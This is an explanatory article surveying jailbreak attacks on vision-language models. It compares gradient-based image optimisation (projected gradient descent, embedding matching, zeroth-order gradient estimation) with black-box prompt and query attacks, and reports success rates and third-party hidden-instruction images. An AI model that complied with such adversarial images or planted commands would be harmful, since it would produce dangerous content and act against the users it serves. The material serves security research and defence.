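# Gradient-based attacks on multimodal language models compared with black-box prompt attacks

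## How a vision-language model reads an image and writes a reply

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and replies in text. Developers usually train these models to refuse requests for harmful help. An input that gets such a model to comply anyway is called a jailbreak, and attackers can search for one in two broad ways. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker uses the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, to calculate how each pixel of an image affects the reply. The attacker can then adjust the pixels until the model complies. In a black-box attack, the attacker sends text or images without using the parameters, reads the replies and tries again.

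Comparing the two kinds of attack takes some knowledge of how a model gets from a user's picture to an answer. Suppose a user attaches a photograph of a kitchen shelf and types "What is on the shelf?"

### From pixels to vectors

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue). A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is therefore 150,528 numbers. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table that holds one vector for every entry in its vocabulary. Each vector is a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The photograph must be converted into vectors of the same length before the language model can process it.

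A vision encoder does the first part of the conversion. In a vision transformer, the encoder cuts the image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, multiplies that list by a learned matrix and adds a marker for the patch's position. Layers of attention then pass information between patches, so the vector for a patch showing half a jar also reflects the other half. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a book-length introduction to the field, explains this design step by step. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used patches 14 pixels on a side, which turn a 224-by-224-pixel image into 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 vectors. Doubling each side of the image to 448 pixels gives 1,024 vectors.

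A projector then maps the encoder's output into the space where the word vectors live. In LLaVA, the open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, the projector is a single matrix:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ is the vision encoder, $Z_v$ is the features it computes, and $W$ is the matrix that turns them into vectors $H_v$ of the same length as word embeddings. MiniGPT-4, built at about the same time by Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023, *MiniGPT-4*), also has a single projection layer, but another module first condenses the encoder's output. According to Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, a 224-pixel image takes up only 32 positions in MiniGPT-4's input.

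Researchers call the projected vectors visual tokens. The name is a little misleading because these vectors, unlike text tokens, don't have to match an entry in the vocabulary table.

The visual tokens come before the question's tokens in a single sequence, which *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes as $[\tilde v_1, \ldots, \tilde v_{N_V}, t_1, \ldots, t_{N_T}]$. The language model processes this sequence under a causal mask, which lets each position draw on earlier positions but not later ones. Every word of the question and the reply can therefore draw on the image.

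Some recent models depart from this design. Brown and colleagues list Kimi K3, whose developers trained the vision encoder from scratch together with the language model, and recent models in Google's Gemma family, which have no separate encoder and feed patches more or less directly into the language model. In Brown and colleagues' own controlled comparison, models without an encoder did worse on questions about images, even with the missing parameters added back elsewhere. For an attacker, these differences change only the details, because all of these designs compute the reply from the pixels through an unbroken chain of arithmetic.

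### From scores to sentences

At the end of the sequence the language model produces a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If token $v$ has logit $z_v$, its probability of coming next is

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Because of the exponential, what counts is the difference between scores, and modest differences go a long way. Take a toy case with only two possible openings, "I" (as in "I cannot help") with a logit of 3 and "Sure" with a logit of 1. The softmax gives them 88% and 12%. Raise the score of "Sure" from 1 to 4 and its probability goes to 73%. The softmax also never outputs an exact zero, so every opening keeps some probability, however small.

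The model picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation for the next. This is autoregressive generation, and it means that the probability of a complete reply is a product. With $x$ for everything the model has received (the photograph, the question, any instructions from the developer) and $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ for the tokens of the reply,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

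Liu and colleagues write the probability of LLaVA's answer as a product, with the image as a separate term in every factor to stress that it affects every word. Each factor also includes the reply so far, so the first few words of an answer can strongly affect the rest.

The product gets tiny very quickly. A hundred tokens at 90% each come to less than 0.003%, so in practice researchers work with the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

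$$L(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

This quantity, the loss, is small when the model is likely to give the reply $y$ and large when it is not. When $y$ is fixed, the model can compute all $T$ terms in a single pass, without generating anything, because every "reply so far" is already known. Developers use the loss to train models, and gradient-based attackers use it too.

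A setting called temperature controls how the model picks each token from the probabilities. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely token. At temperature 1, it samples according to the softmax probabilities, often after discarding the least likely tokens. The same request can then be refused on one try and answered on the next, so Qi and colleagues sampled ten replies for each harmful instruction in their main test. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Uncontrolled Variable* that the commercial models they queried varied from run to run even at temperature 0.

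### Where refusals come from

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text from the internet, but not to be helpful or harmless. Developers add those habits afterwards, mostly by two methods. In instruction tuning, they show the model examples of requests with good replies and adjust its parameters to lower the loss on the replies. If some examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of several replies they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers then train the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly.

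Both methods work on the same next-token probabilities, so that after a harmful request, the tokens that open a refusal take up most of the probability. Neither method adds a separate checker that inspects and blocks requests, though a company may wrap such a filter around its product. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures refusal by adding up the softmax probability that a model assigns, at the start of its reply, to the first tokens of 17 standard refusal phrases. The measure is rough, since "I" can begin "I can" as easily as "I cannot", but it reflects that refusal is mechanically a matter of degree.

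The early open vision-language models had little or no safety training of their own and got their refusals from the language model inside them. Zhu and colleagues built MiniGPT-4 around Vicuna, an open chat model, and kept Vicuna's parameters frozen while they trained the projection layer on about five million image-text pairs and later on some 3,500 detailed descriptions. Qi and colleagues point out that with no image attached, such a model is identical to Vicuna and refuses whatever Vicuna refuses. Vicuna's developers had tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT, which also taught it to decline harmful instructions as ChatGPT does.

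Liu and colleagues froze LLaVA's language model only in the first stage of training. In the second stage, they updated it on 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning about pictures. As a side effect, this could make LLaVA refuse different requests from the original language model.

Even if the language model is left unchanged when vision is added, it learned its refusals from text, and an attached image gives it vectors that were not part of that training. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) attributes the weaker safety of these models to image inputs moving their internal representations away from the region where safety training took place.

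That account fits some models better than others. Li and colleagues gave ten open models harmful requests with various images attached. As expected, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused less often when a harmful picture came with the requests, 76.9% of the time compared with 90.7% for plain text. But Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with a blank image (95.6%) than with no image (85.6%). Five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the requests whatever the image. The wording of the request mattered far more than the picture. When the researchers paired harmful images with harmless, unrelated questions, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time.

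Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of attaching an image by adding the same blank canvas to every prompt. On harmless questions that sound risky, the refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 12% to 63%, while that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. On harmful requests, the canvas mostly made models safer, though it made two open models less safe. A blank image can therefore raise or lower a refusal rate by tens of percentage points. An experiment that compares an optimised image with no image will mix this effect with that of the attack, so an ordinary image is a better baseline.

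### Gradients, adversarial examples and attack success

The loss $L$ depends on the image through the encoder, the projector and the language model, and each of these is a chain of smooth or nearly smooth operations. It therefore makes sense to ask how $L$ would change if one pixel value became slightly larger. The gradient is the list of all these answers, one for every input number:

$$\nabla_x L = \left( \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1}, \ldots, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_n} \right)$$

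For the kitchen photograph, $n$ is 150,528. If the attacker changes the pixels by a small amount $\delta$, the loss changes by approximately $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$, so the gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the model, which takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the model forwards. Training uses the same algorithm, but adjusts the model's parameters instead of the pixels. The attacker needs those parameters to run backpropagation, and a user who can only send messages to a company's servers does not have them.

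An adversarial example is an input designed to make a neural network misbehave. The classic case is a photograph with a change too slight for a person to notice, but the change can also be visible. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, observe that a user who attacks a chatbot has nobody to hide the image from. Stealth matters when the victim is someone else, such as a person whose assistant opens an email from the attacker.

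The term "jailbreak" comes from locked-down phones, where it means getting round the manufacturer's restrictions. A jailbreak of a language model need not be an adversarial example in the technical sense, since a cleverly worded message written without optimisation can also work.

Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that some judge counts as harmful compliance. For $N$ requests $q_i$ with replies $y_i$, and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for harmful compliance and 0 otherwise,

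$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J(q_i, y_i)$$

The measured success rate depends heavily on $J$. Carlini and colleagues counted a success whenever a chosen toxic word appeared anywhere in the output, and they report that this test counted as a success a reply in which Vicuna swore and then said it was only kidding. Qi and colleagues read the replies to their 40 instructions themselves. Zhang and colleagues scored the replies to 100 harmful prompts with HarmBench's classifier, a model trained for that task. Comparing figures from such different tests requires a good deal of care. The success rate also can't be calculated just by subtracting refusals, because a reply can avoid refusing and still contain nothing harmful.

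With an ordinary image and no attack, MiniGPT-4 gave harmful output in 20.0% to 50.1% of attempts in Qi and colleagues' test, depending on the category of request. An attack that succeeds half the time against such a model may therefore have had very little effect.

### How the two lines of work met

Research on adversarial examples took off around 2013 and 2014, when researchers found that they could alter an image very slightly and make an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to a category, label it as almost anything they liked. By 2023, ten years of work on defences had not solved the problem. Jailbreaking developed separately and with much less mathematics. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people found by trial and error that role-play, distraction and invented pretexts could get it to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and they shared the prompts on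 social media. Carlini and colleagues remark that such anecdotes were hard to study scientifically.

Three papers in the summer of 2023 brought optimisation to jailbreaking. The first, by Qi and colleagues in June, studied how adding vision affects a model's security and looked for a universal attack, meaning one image that works with many different harmful requests. Within days, Carlini and colleagues asked more generally whether safety training holds up against the worst input an adversary can construct. They concluded that the optimisation methods then available for text were too weak to settle the question for text-only models, but attacks using images succeeded against the vision-language models they tried. In July, Zou and colleagues turned to text. Qi and colleagues, in a later version of their paper, describe that work as concentrating on optimised strings of text that were both universal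 and transferable, meaning that a string prepared on one model could also work on another.

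## What the attacker can see and control

All three papers used gradients, which a person typing into a commercial chatbot cannot compute. Researchers therefore classify attackers by their access to the model, using the terms white-box, grey-box and black-box from software testing.

### Levels of access

With white-box access, the attacker has the parameters of the whole system, from the vision encoder to the language model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines white-box access as access to weights, activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) and gradients, plus the ability to fine-tune the model. Everyone who downloads an open model has all of this. They could also retrain the model until it stopped refusing, so optimising an image is a roundabout way to get a harmful answer. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language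 Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) say white-box attacks are worth studying because they show how vulnerable a model is in the worst case.

With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read replies. In the notation used earlier, the attacker can draw replies $y$ from $p(y \mid x)$ but never sees the value of $p(y \mid x)$.

Grey-box access covers everything between white-box and black-box access, and two cases matter for images. In one, the attacker has the vision encoder $g$ but not the language model, and so can compute an image's features and their gradient but not the reply. In the other, the attacker sees output probabilities, which some services return along with the text.

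Attacks also differ in which text the attacker can write. Carlini and colleagues assume that a chat user controls only the text between the special markers that the product puts around each message. In some earlier attacks on language models, the attacker also controlled the text immediately before the reply, which is realistic for code completion but not for a chatbot. The position of the attacker's text can make a big difference. When Carlini and colleagues let an existing text attack alter up to 30 tokens, it succeeded against the open model LLaMA 2% of the time with those tokens before the question and 61% with them after it. Against Vicuna, which had safety training, the figures were 6% and 8%.

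An attacker with still more control can write the first words of the reply and let the model continue, which researchers call prefilling. Prefilling doesn't require knowing the model's parameters. Anyone who runs an open model can do it, and a company can offer it to customers who otherwise see only replies. It is therefore best treated as an extra capability that can come with any level of access.

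Published labels often depart from these definitions. *PA-Attack* (2026) calls attackers with access to only the vision encoder "gray-box", while *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) calls them "white-box". Labels for access to output probabilities vary even more. The auditing paper puts them under grey-box access, while *Innocence in the Crossfire* (2025) and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) put logits under white-box. *When Alignment Fails* (2025), which deals with models that control robots, lets a black-box attacker see numerical scores. Jain and colleagues classify 36 of 65 works as black-box, 16 as white-box, four as grey-box and nine as mixed. Because labels are so inconsistent, the small number of grey-box attacks may partly reflect the labels their inventors chose.

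### Access is not method

An attacker with white-box access doesn't have to use gradients. A hand-written prompt works the same way whether or not its author could have inspected the model's parameters. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026), for example, describes an attack that uses no gradients, even though the parameters of its target, Qwen-VL, are public. The attack exploits the model's ability to read text in pictures.

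Attackers can optimise an image without gradients. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, optimised images against closed models using only the models' written replies. At each step, they changed a random square of the image slightly, asked the model to compare the new version with the old one, and kept the change if the model picked the new version. Asking which of two pictures was less likely to contain a dog worked much better than asking the model how sure it was, from 1 to 100, that a picture contained one. When they asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B for such ratings, the answers were mostly 0, 5 or 95, which is too coarse to register a slight improvement.

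The attack started with 57 photographs that every model had recognised correctly. Afterwards, GPT-4o mini answered that the object was absent in 50.8% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 35.1% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 14.0%. These results show that black-box access is enough to optimise an image, though they measure recognition errors rather than harmful replies, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

| What the attacker holds | Hand-written prompts | Optimisation without true gradients | Optimisation with true gradients |
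|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | Yes | Yes, by running the model forwards only | Yes, through the whole model |
| Vision encoder | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the encoder only |
| Output probabilities | Yes | Yes, by comparing probabilities | Only on a surrogate |
| Replies only | Yes | Yes, by judging or comparing replies | Only on a surrogate |

A surrogate is another model whose internals the attacker can access and use to prepare the attack. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls its setting black-box because the attacker cannot access the victim model's internals, although the method computes gradients on surrogates throughout.

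### Matching an image to a target

Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, showed how much an attacker can do with the vision encoder alone. They split a harmful request in two. The text asks a vague question about whatever is in the image, and the image supplies the forbidden subject. To hide that subject, they looked for an innocent-looking image that the encoder would turn into almost the same vector as a picture of it:

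$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x \in B} \; \lVert g(x) - g(x_{\text{target}}) \rVert_2$$

Here $x_{\text{target}}$ is the picture to imitate and $B$ is the set of images the attacker is willing to use. The method computes the target's vector once, then takes a starting image (a photograph, a white square or random noise) and measures the distance between its vector and the target's. It follows the gradient back through the encoder to the pixels, adjusts them and repeats. This took 10 to 15 minutes on one modest graphics card. The calculation never involves the language model or a reply.

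The method works because the language model receives features computed from the image, not the pixels. If two images produce the same features, the model can't distinguish them, however different they look to a person.

Shayegani and colleagues tested the attack on two open models, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2, in eight categories of prohibited content. They ran each combination of image and question 25 times, and three people judged the replies. With the best type of target, which combined a picture with written words, the attack succeeded 87.0% of the time on LLaVA and 63.3% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. The researchers attributed the lower figure to LLaMA-Adapter V2's poorer grasp of images rather than to better safety.

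Shayegani and colleagues almost never succeeded when they used a written description as the target, with success rates of 0.7% and 0.6%. Their encoder was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. But its text vectors still lie in a separate region from its image vectors, and the researchers suspect that an image pushed towards the text region no longer resembles anything the model has learned to interpret.

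At best, the disguised image has the same effect as the undisguised target, so if a model refuses the vague question with the target picture attached, the disguise won't help. The jailbreak comes from splitting the request into a vague question and a picture, which anyone can do by hand. Gradients help hide the target picture from a filter or a person who might inspect the image.

The 2023 results also depended on the common practice of reusing public encoders. According to *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), LLaVA, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 all used a public encoder with its parameters unchanged, so an attacker could download the exact component without knowing anything else about the model. A company can prevent this by training its own encoder and keeping it private. Open models include the encoder in the download, and *Breaking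 the weakest link* justifies its threat model on that basis, naming Qwen-VL and Phi-Vision among others. Its attacks, however, aim to make models describe images falsely, not comply with harmful requests.

Shayegani and colleagues accurately describe their access to the language model as black-box, but the attack on the system as a whole is grey-box, as Jain and colleagues classify it.

### Estimating a gradient from pairs of queries

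*Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) introduced ZO-SPSA (zeroth-order simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which is harder to classify. "Zeroth-order" means the method uses only values of the loss, not its derivatives.

At each step, the attacker draws a random number $\Delta_i$ for every pixel value, nudges the whole image a tiny distance $h$ in that random direction and then the same distance in the opposite direction, and measures the loss both times. The estimate for pixel value $i$ is

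$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{L(x + h\Delta) - L(x - h\Delta)}{2h\,\Delta_i}$$

To see why this has anything to do with the gradient, write $g_j$ for the true gradient at pixel value $j$. For small $h$, the numerator is about $2h \sum_j g_j \Delta_j$, so

$$\hat{g}_i \approx g_i + \sum_{j \neq i} g_j \frac{\Delta_j}{\Delta_i}$$

The first term is the number the attacker wants. The rest is noise from the other pixels, equally likely to be positive or negative. Guan and colleagues keep only the sign of each estimate, move each pixel by a fixed amount according to that sign, and return the image to the permitted range. Projected gradient descent does the same with true gradients.

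In a 224-by-224-pixel image, the noise in the estimate for one pixel value comes from more than 150,000 others. If they all mattered equally, a single estimate would give the right direction for that value about 50.08% of the time. This small advantage adds up across the image, but progress is slow. Guan and colleagues allowed 50,000 forward passes, and their attack took 22 to 55 hours depending on the model, while Qi and colleagues' method, which uses true gradients, took 3 to 9 hours. The slower attack used less memory, 16 gigabytes instead of 32 for MiniGPT-4.

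The best result was 83.0% on InstructBLIP, an open model from 2023, judged by hand on 100 harmful requests. LLaVA reached 73.0% and MiniGPT-4 60.0%. These figures come from images that the attack could alter without limit, although the abstract mentions imperceptible changes. The paper also gives no figure for the same requests with an ordinary image. The attack still seems to have a large effect, because in a separate test with GPT-4o as judge, InstructBLIP's rate was 5.0% to 40.0% with an ordinary image, depending on the category, and 80.0% to 93.8% with an unrestricted attack image.

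According to the results tables, the paper's other prominent number, 64.18%, is the share of InstructBLIP's replies that were toxic when it was shown an image made on MiniGPT-4. The introduction mistakenly presents it as success on MiniGPT-4. Without an attack, 34.2% of InstructBLIP's replies were toxic. The test uses an automatic classifier to score the toxicity of a model's continuations of sentences from the web, so it doesn't measure compliance with harmful requests. Images made on the other two models raised MiniGPT-4's toxic share from 34.8% to at most 47.84%.

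It is less clear how much of this comes from following the gradient. Guan and colleagues report that the loss fluctuated within a band instead of falling steadily. When they varied the number of steps with a smaller nudge, the toxic share was 54.0% after 10,000 steps and 36.0% after 30,000. LLaVA's toxic share was between 61.4% and 61.6% whichever of the three models the image came from. Noise in the picture might account for part of the effect, and a comparison with random noise would help settle this.

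Whether ZO-SPSA is black-box depends on what an attacker needs to compute its loss, $L$. Guan and colleagues define $L$ as the negative log-probability of harmful sentences they chose in advance, which someone who sees only the model's replies can't calculate. *VERA-V* (2025) notes the same problem with its own objective and instead uses a judge's score of how harmful the reply is. In *Zer0-Jack*, Chen, Wang and Wei (2024) had already applied a similar estimator to one small patch of the image at a time, which reduces the noise. They too call their attack black-box, but say it needs the model's output logits or probabilities. They report 98.2% success on MiniGPT-4, but for GPT-4o they give an example and no success rate.

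The size of the nudge is another obstacle to using ZO-SPSA on a commercial service. Guan and colleagues set $h$ to 0.0001, but an ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour, so its smallest step is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Saving the two nudged images in such a file would round away nearly all the difference between them. The researchers didn't have this problem because they ran open models on their own computer. ZO-SPSA is gradient-free, but "grey-box" describes its access better than "black-box".

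### When the attacker is not the user

So far the attacker has been the person typing. Carlini and colleagues call this a malicious user and contrast it with a malicious third party, who plants material for an honest user's system to read, such as a picture in an email.

A third party has less control than a malicious user with the same knowledge of the model. The honest user writes the question, so the third party's image has to work with wording the attacker can't choose. The image also has to look harmless, and the attacker may get only one try and may never see the reply. An attacker with an account on the same service can at least test the image beforehand. The aim is usually different too. A third party gains little from a forbidden answer that only the victim will read, but may gain a lot by changing what the victim's assistant writes or does.

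Shayegani and colleagues tried three everyday requests: a cover letter, a message about groceries and an email asking for a day off. They attached images with hidden subjects and counted an attack as successful when the reply fulfilled the request but also included the hidden subject. Average success rates ranged from 75% to 81% for LLaVA and from 36% to 42% for LLaMA-Adapter V2, depending on the type of target.

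Hiding a command in an image was harder. Shayegani and colleagues made images that imitated a picture of a written instruction, such as one to talk like a pirate, and asked the model to read the text in the image. LLaVA both read and obeyed that instruction in 62% of attempts at a temperature of 0.1, but in only 12% at a temperature of 1. They suggest that CLIP was trained mostly on pictures of objects rather than of abstract instructions, and that LLaVA was trained to describe images rather than follow instructions in them.

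## How gradients turn an image into an attack

Shayegani and colleagues used only the vision encoder, so they could choose which features an image would produce but could not aim for a particular reply. In June 2023, Qi and colleagues showed how an attacker with all the model's parameters can do so. Much of the later work on optimised images started from their method, and *Mosaic* (2026), which presents a newer attack, begins its short history of gradient-based jailbreaks with it.

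### Choosing a reply and working backwards

The attacker begins with a list of texts $y_1, \ldots, y_m$ that the model would normally avoid writing. For any candidate image, the loss defined earlier measures how unlikely the model is to write each text. The attacker adds up these losses and looks for the image with the smallest total:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{x \in B} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(y_i \mid x)$$

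As before, $B$ is the set of permitted images. Each term is a sum over tokens, so a good image has to make every token of every text likely, given the tokens before it.

Qi and colleagues used 66 target sentences. Of these, 21 were derogatory about a gender, 28 about a race and 17 about humanity in general. The researchers got the sentences by prompting the original LLaMA, which had no safety training, and removed repetitive and harmless ones by hand.

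The optimisation adjusts the image only to make the 66 sentences likely, and its objective doesn't include a harmful request. Qi and colleagues paired the image with harmful requests only after the optimisation had finished, so if the model then complied with a request for, say, disinformation, this was a side effect of the optimisation.

Later attacks often include requests. In *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models*, Hao, Hooi and colleagues (2024) minimised $-\log p(y_k \mid t_k, x)$, where $t_k$ is a harmful instruction and the targets $y_k$ include replies that agree to it.

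### Small steps within a limit

Backpropagation gives the gradient of the total loss with respect to every pixel value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses it to change the image a little at a time:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_B\left( x^{(k)} - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left( \nabla_x L_{\text{total}}(x^{(k)}) \right) \right)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient, so every pixel value moves by the same amount $\alpha$, up or down. The minus sign makes the loss fall. The projection $\Pi_B$ then moves any value outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range.

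The usual limit is a maximum change $\varepsilon$ for each pixel value, measured from the starting image $x^{(0)}$:

$$\left| x_i - x_i^{(0)} \right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

With $\varepsilon = 16/255$, a colour value that starts at 100 on the scale of 0 to 255 can end up anywhere from 84 to 116. If a step takes it to 117, the projection moves it back to 116. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attack can change all 150,528 of them by the full 16.

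Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1/255, one level of brightness. A pixel value can then reach a limit of 16/255 in 16 steps, but they ran 5,000. The right direction for one pixel depends on all the others, so the attack has to keep revising earlier moves as the image changes. At each step, the researchers used a random batch of 8 target sentences, about as many as would fit in the graphics card's memory, so each sentence came up roughly 600 times. They stopped at 5,000 steps because the loss had roughly levelled off.

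The attack images that started from a photograph of a panda had limits of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 on how far each colour value could change. The largest limit allows a change of about a quarter of the full range. Another image started from random noise and could use any pixel values.

PGD grew out of the fast gradient sign method, a simpler attack that takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, reproduce its best-known demonstration, by Goodfellow and colleagues. An image classifier was 57.7% confident that a photograph showed a panda. After a change of 0.007 per pixel value, less than two levels out of 255, it was 99.3% confident that the photograph showed a gibbon. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that each pixel has hardly any influence, but an image has so many pixels that the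 effects add up when an attacker changes all of them in the right direction.

### A toy example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a vision-language model either agrees to a harmful request or refuses it, and let $s$ be the log-odds of agreeing:

$$s = \log \frac{p(\text{agree})}{p(\text{refuse})}$$

With an ordinary photograph $s$ is −3, which means the model agrees about 5% of the time. The image has 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The average size of the gradient of $s$, ignoring plus and minus signs, is 0.0005. An attacker who moves every value by $\varepsilon = 16/255$ in whichever direction raises $s$ gets

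$$\Delta s \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \right| = \frac{16}{255} \times 150{,}528 \times 0.0005 \approx 4.7$$

This takes the log-odds from −3 to about +1.7 and the probability of agreeing from 5% to 85%.

Each pixel value contributes only about 0.00003 to that change. If the attacker moved every value by the same amount but in random directions, most of the contributions would cancel. If the gradients were all the same size, the typical change in $s$ would be about 0.012, and the model would still agree about 5% of the time.

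The calculation is a linear approximation that assumes the gradient stays the same as the image changes, which is roughly true for tiny changes and often false for larger ones. Pixel values already close to 0 or 1 also may not have room to move the full distance. By this formula, a limit of 64/255 would raise $s$ by almost 19 and make agreement practically certain, but real attacks gain much less from a looser limit, as the results below show. PGD works better than a single large step because it recalculates the gradient at each step and relies on the approximation only over a distance of $\alpha$.

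### The image as a tuned prompt

Qi and colleagues took their idea from prompt tuning, a way to adapt a language model without changing its parameters. A developer places extra vectors in front of the user's text and adjusts them by gradient descent until the model does a task well. This can work about as well as retraining the model and may need only a few examples.

In MiniGPT-4, the image's 32 vectors have the same role. Optimising the pixels changes these vectors, so the attack amounts to tuning a prompt for a harmful task. Qi and colleagues treated the 66 sentences as a few examples of a "jailbroken mode" and hoped the model would generalise from them, as it does from examples of an ordinary task.

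They describe the two procedures as technically identical, which is slightly too strong. A developer can give the extra vectors any values, while an attacker can reach only the vectors that the encoder and projector compute from a permitted image. A small $\varepsilon$ restricts those vectors further.

### What the 2023 experiment found

Qi and colleagues attacked three 13-billion-parameter models. Two of them, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, contained Vicuna. The third was a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, whose developers had used both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers kept the language model frozen, unlike in the original LLaVA, to preserve its safety training.

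Only MiniGPT-4 got the main test, in which the researchers sampled ten replies to each of 40 harmful instructions and judged them by hand. All three models took an automatic toxicity test of the kind described earlier, with 1,225 sentence openings. The researchers counted a continuation as toxic if its score for any of six kinds of toxicity exceeded 0.5. The results for MiniGPT-4, in per cent, were:

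| Image | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 | 34.8 |
| Optimised, limit 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Optimised, limit 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Optimised, limit 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 | 67.2 |
| Optimised, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 | 66.0 |

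Success on identity attacks rose from 26.2% to 78.5% with no limit on changes to the image, and toxic continuations rose from 34.8% to 67.2% with a limit of 64/255. Both increases were still large at the smallest limit, 16/255, which produced more than half of the rise in toxic continuations. Removing the limit did not increase toxic continuations beyond their level at 64/255.

The percentages in the table fit a split of the 40 instructions into 13, 9, 15 and 3. If that is right, the overall success rate was about 40% with the ordinary image, 67% at 16/255 and 82% with no limit. The hostility to humanity category would then contain three instructions, so its drop from 73.3% to 53.3% between two limits may well be chance.

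On InstructBLIP, toxic continuations rose from 34.2% to 61.3%. On the LLaVA model, which is built on LLaMA-2-Chat, they rose from 9.2% to 52.3%, so LLaMA-2-Chat's more thorough safety training lowered the initial rate but didn't prevent the attack. Qi and colleagues report only the toxicity test for these two models, not compliance with harmful requests.

Text optimised for the same objective worked less well, and images made on one model had mixed success against the other two.

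### Why one image can work for many requests

None of the 66 target sentences gave instructions for a crime or made false medical claims, yet the unlimited image raised success on violence and disinformation by more than 30 percentage points each. If the image had only made those sentences more likely, success in both categories should have stayed about the same. The identity attacks in the replies also targeted groups missing from the list, including Jewish and Muslim people and people with disabilities. Qi and colleagues concluded that the image had made the model more harmful in general, which makes it a universal attack.

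This is plausible given how the model computes a reply. The attack can't adjust the probability of each sentence separately, because the same parameters produce all of them. It can only change the visual tokens, which influence every later word. If the easiest way to make abusive sentences likely is to weaken whatever normally leads to a polite or cautious reply, that weakening will remain when a different request follows the image. The image then shifts the whole distribution $p(y \mid x)$, including replies to requests that weren't used in the optimisation. Qi and colleagues inferred this from the model's behaviour and didn't look for the change in its internal activations.

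A rise in harmful replies can have other causes, such as the presence of any image. Hao and colleagues found that attaching even a blank image had a substantial effect on MiniGPT-4. But this can't explain the difference between the rows of the table, because Qi and colleagues' baseline also had an image.

The image might also have made the model's language more hostile without making it more compliant. The toxicity test offers some evidence of this. The optimised image with a limit of 64/255 raised the share of continuations that attacked someone's identity from 2.7% to 15.9%, but the share of sexually explicit ones only from 12.2% to 16.9%, so the shift leaned towards the content of the target sentences. However, hostile language poorly explains the results on violence and crime, because those replies included guides to committing murder and arson, and the researchers counted a reply only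 if it contained the harmful content requested.

Another test used 1,000 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies from a language model. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 9.4% of MiniGPT-4's replies with the ordinary image and 24.7% with the attack image whose pixel changes were limited to 32/255. Flags for self-harm instructions, a subject absent from the targets, rose from zero to 0.8%, a small increase but consistent with the hand-judged results. The overall rate was much lower than in those results, partly because such classifiers miss many harmful replies, according to Qi and colleagues.

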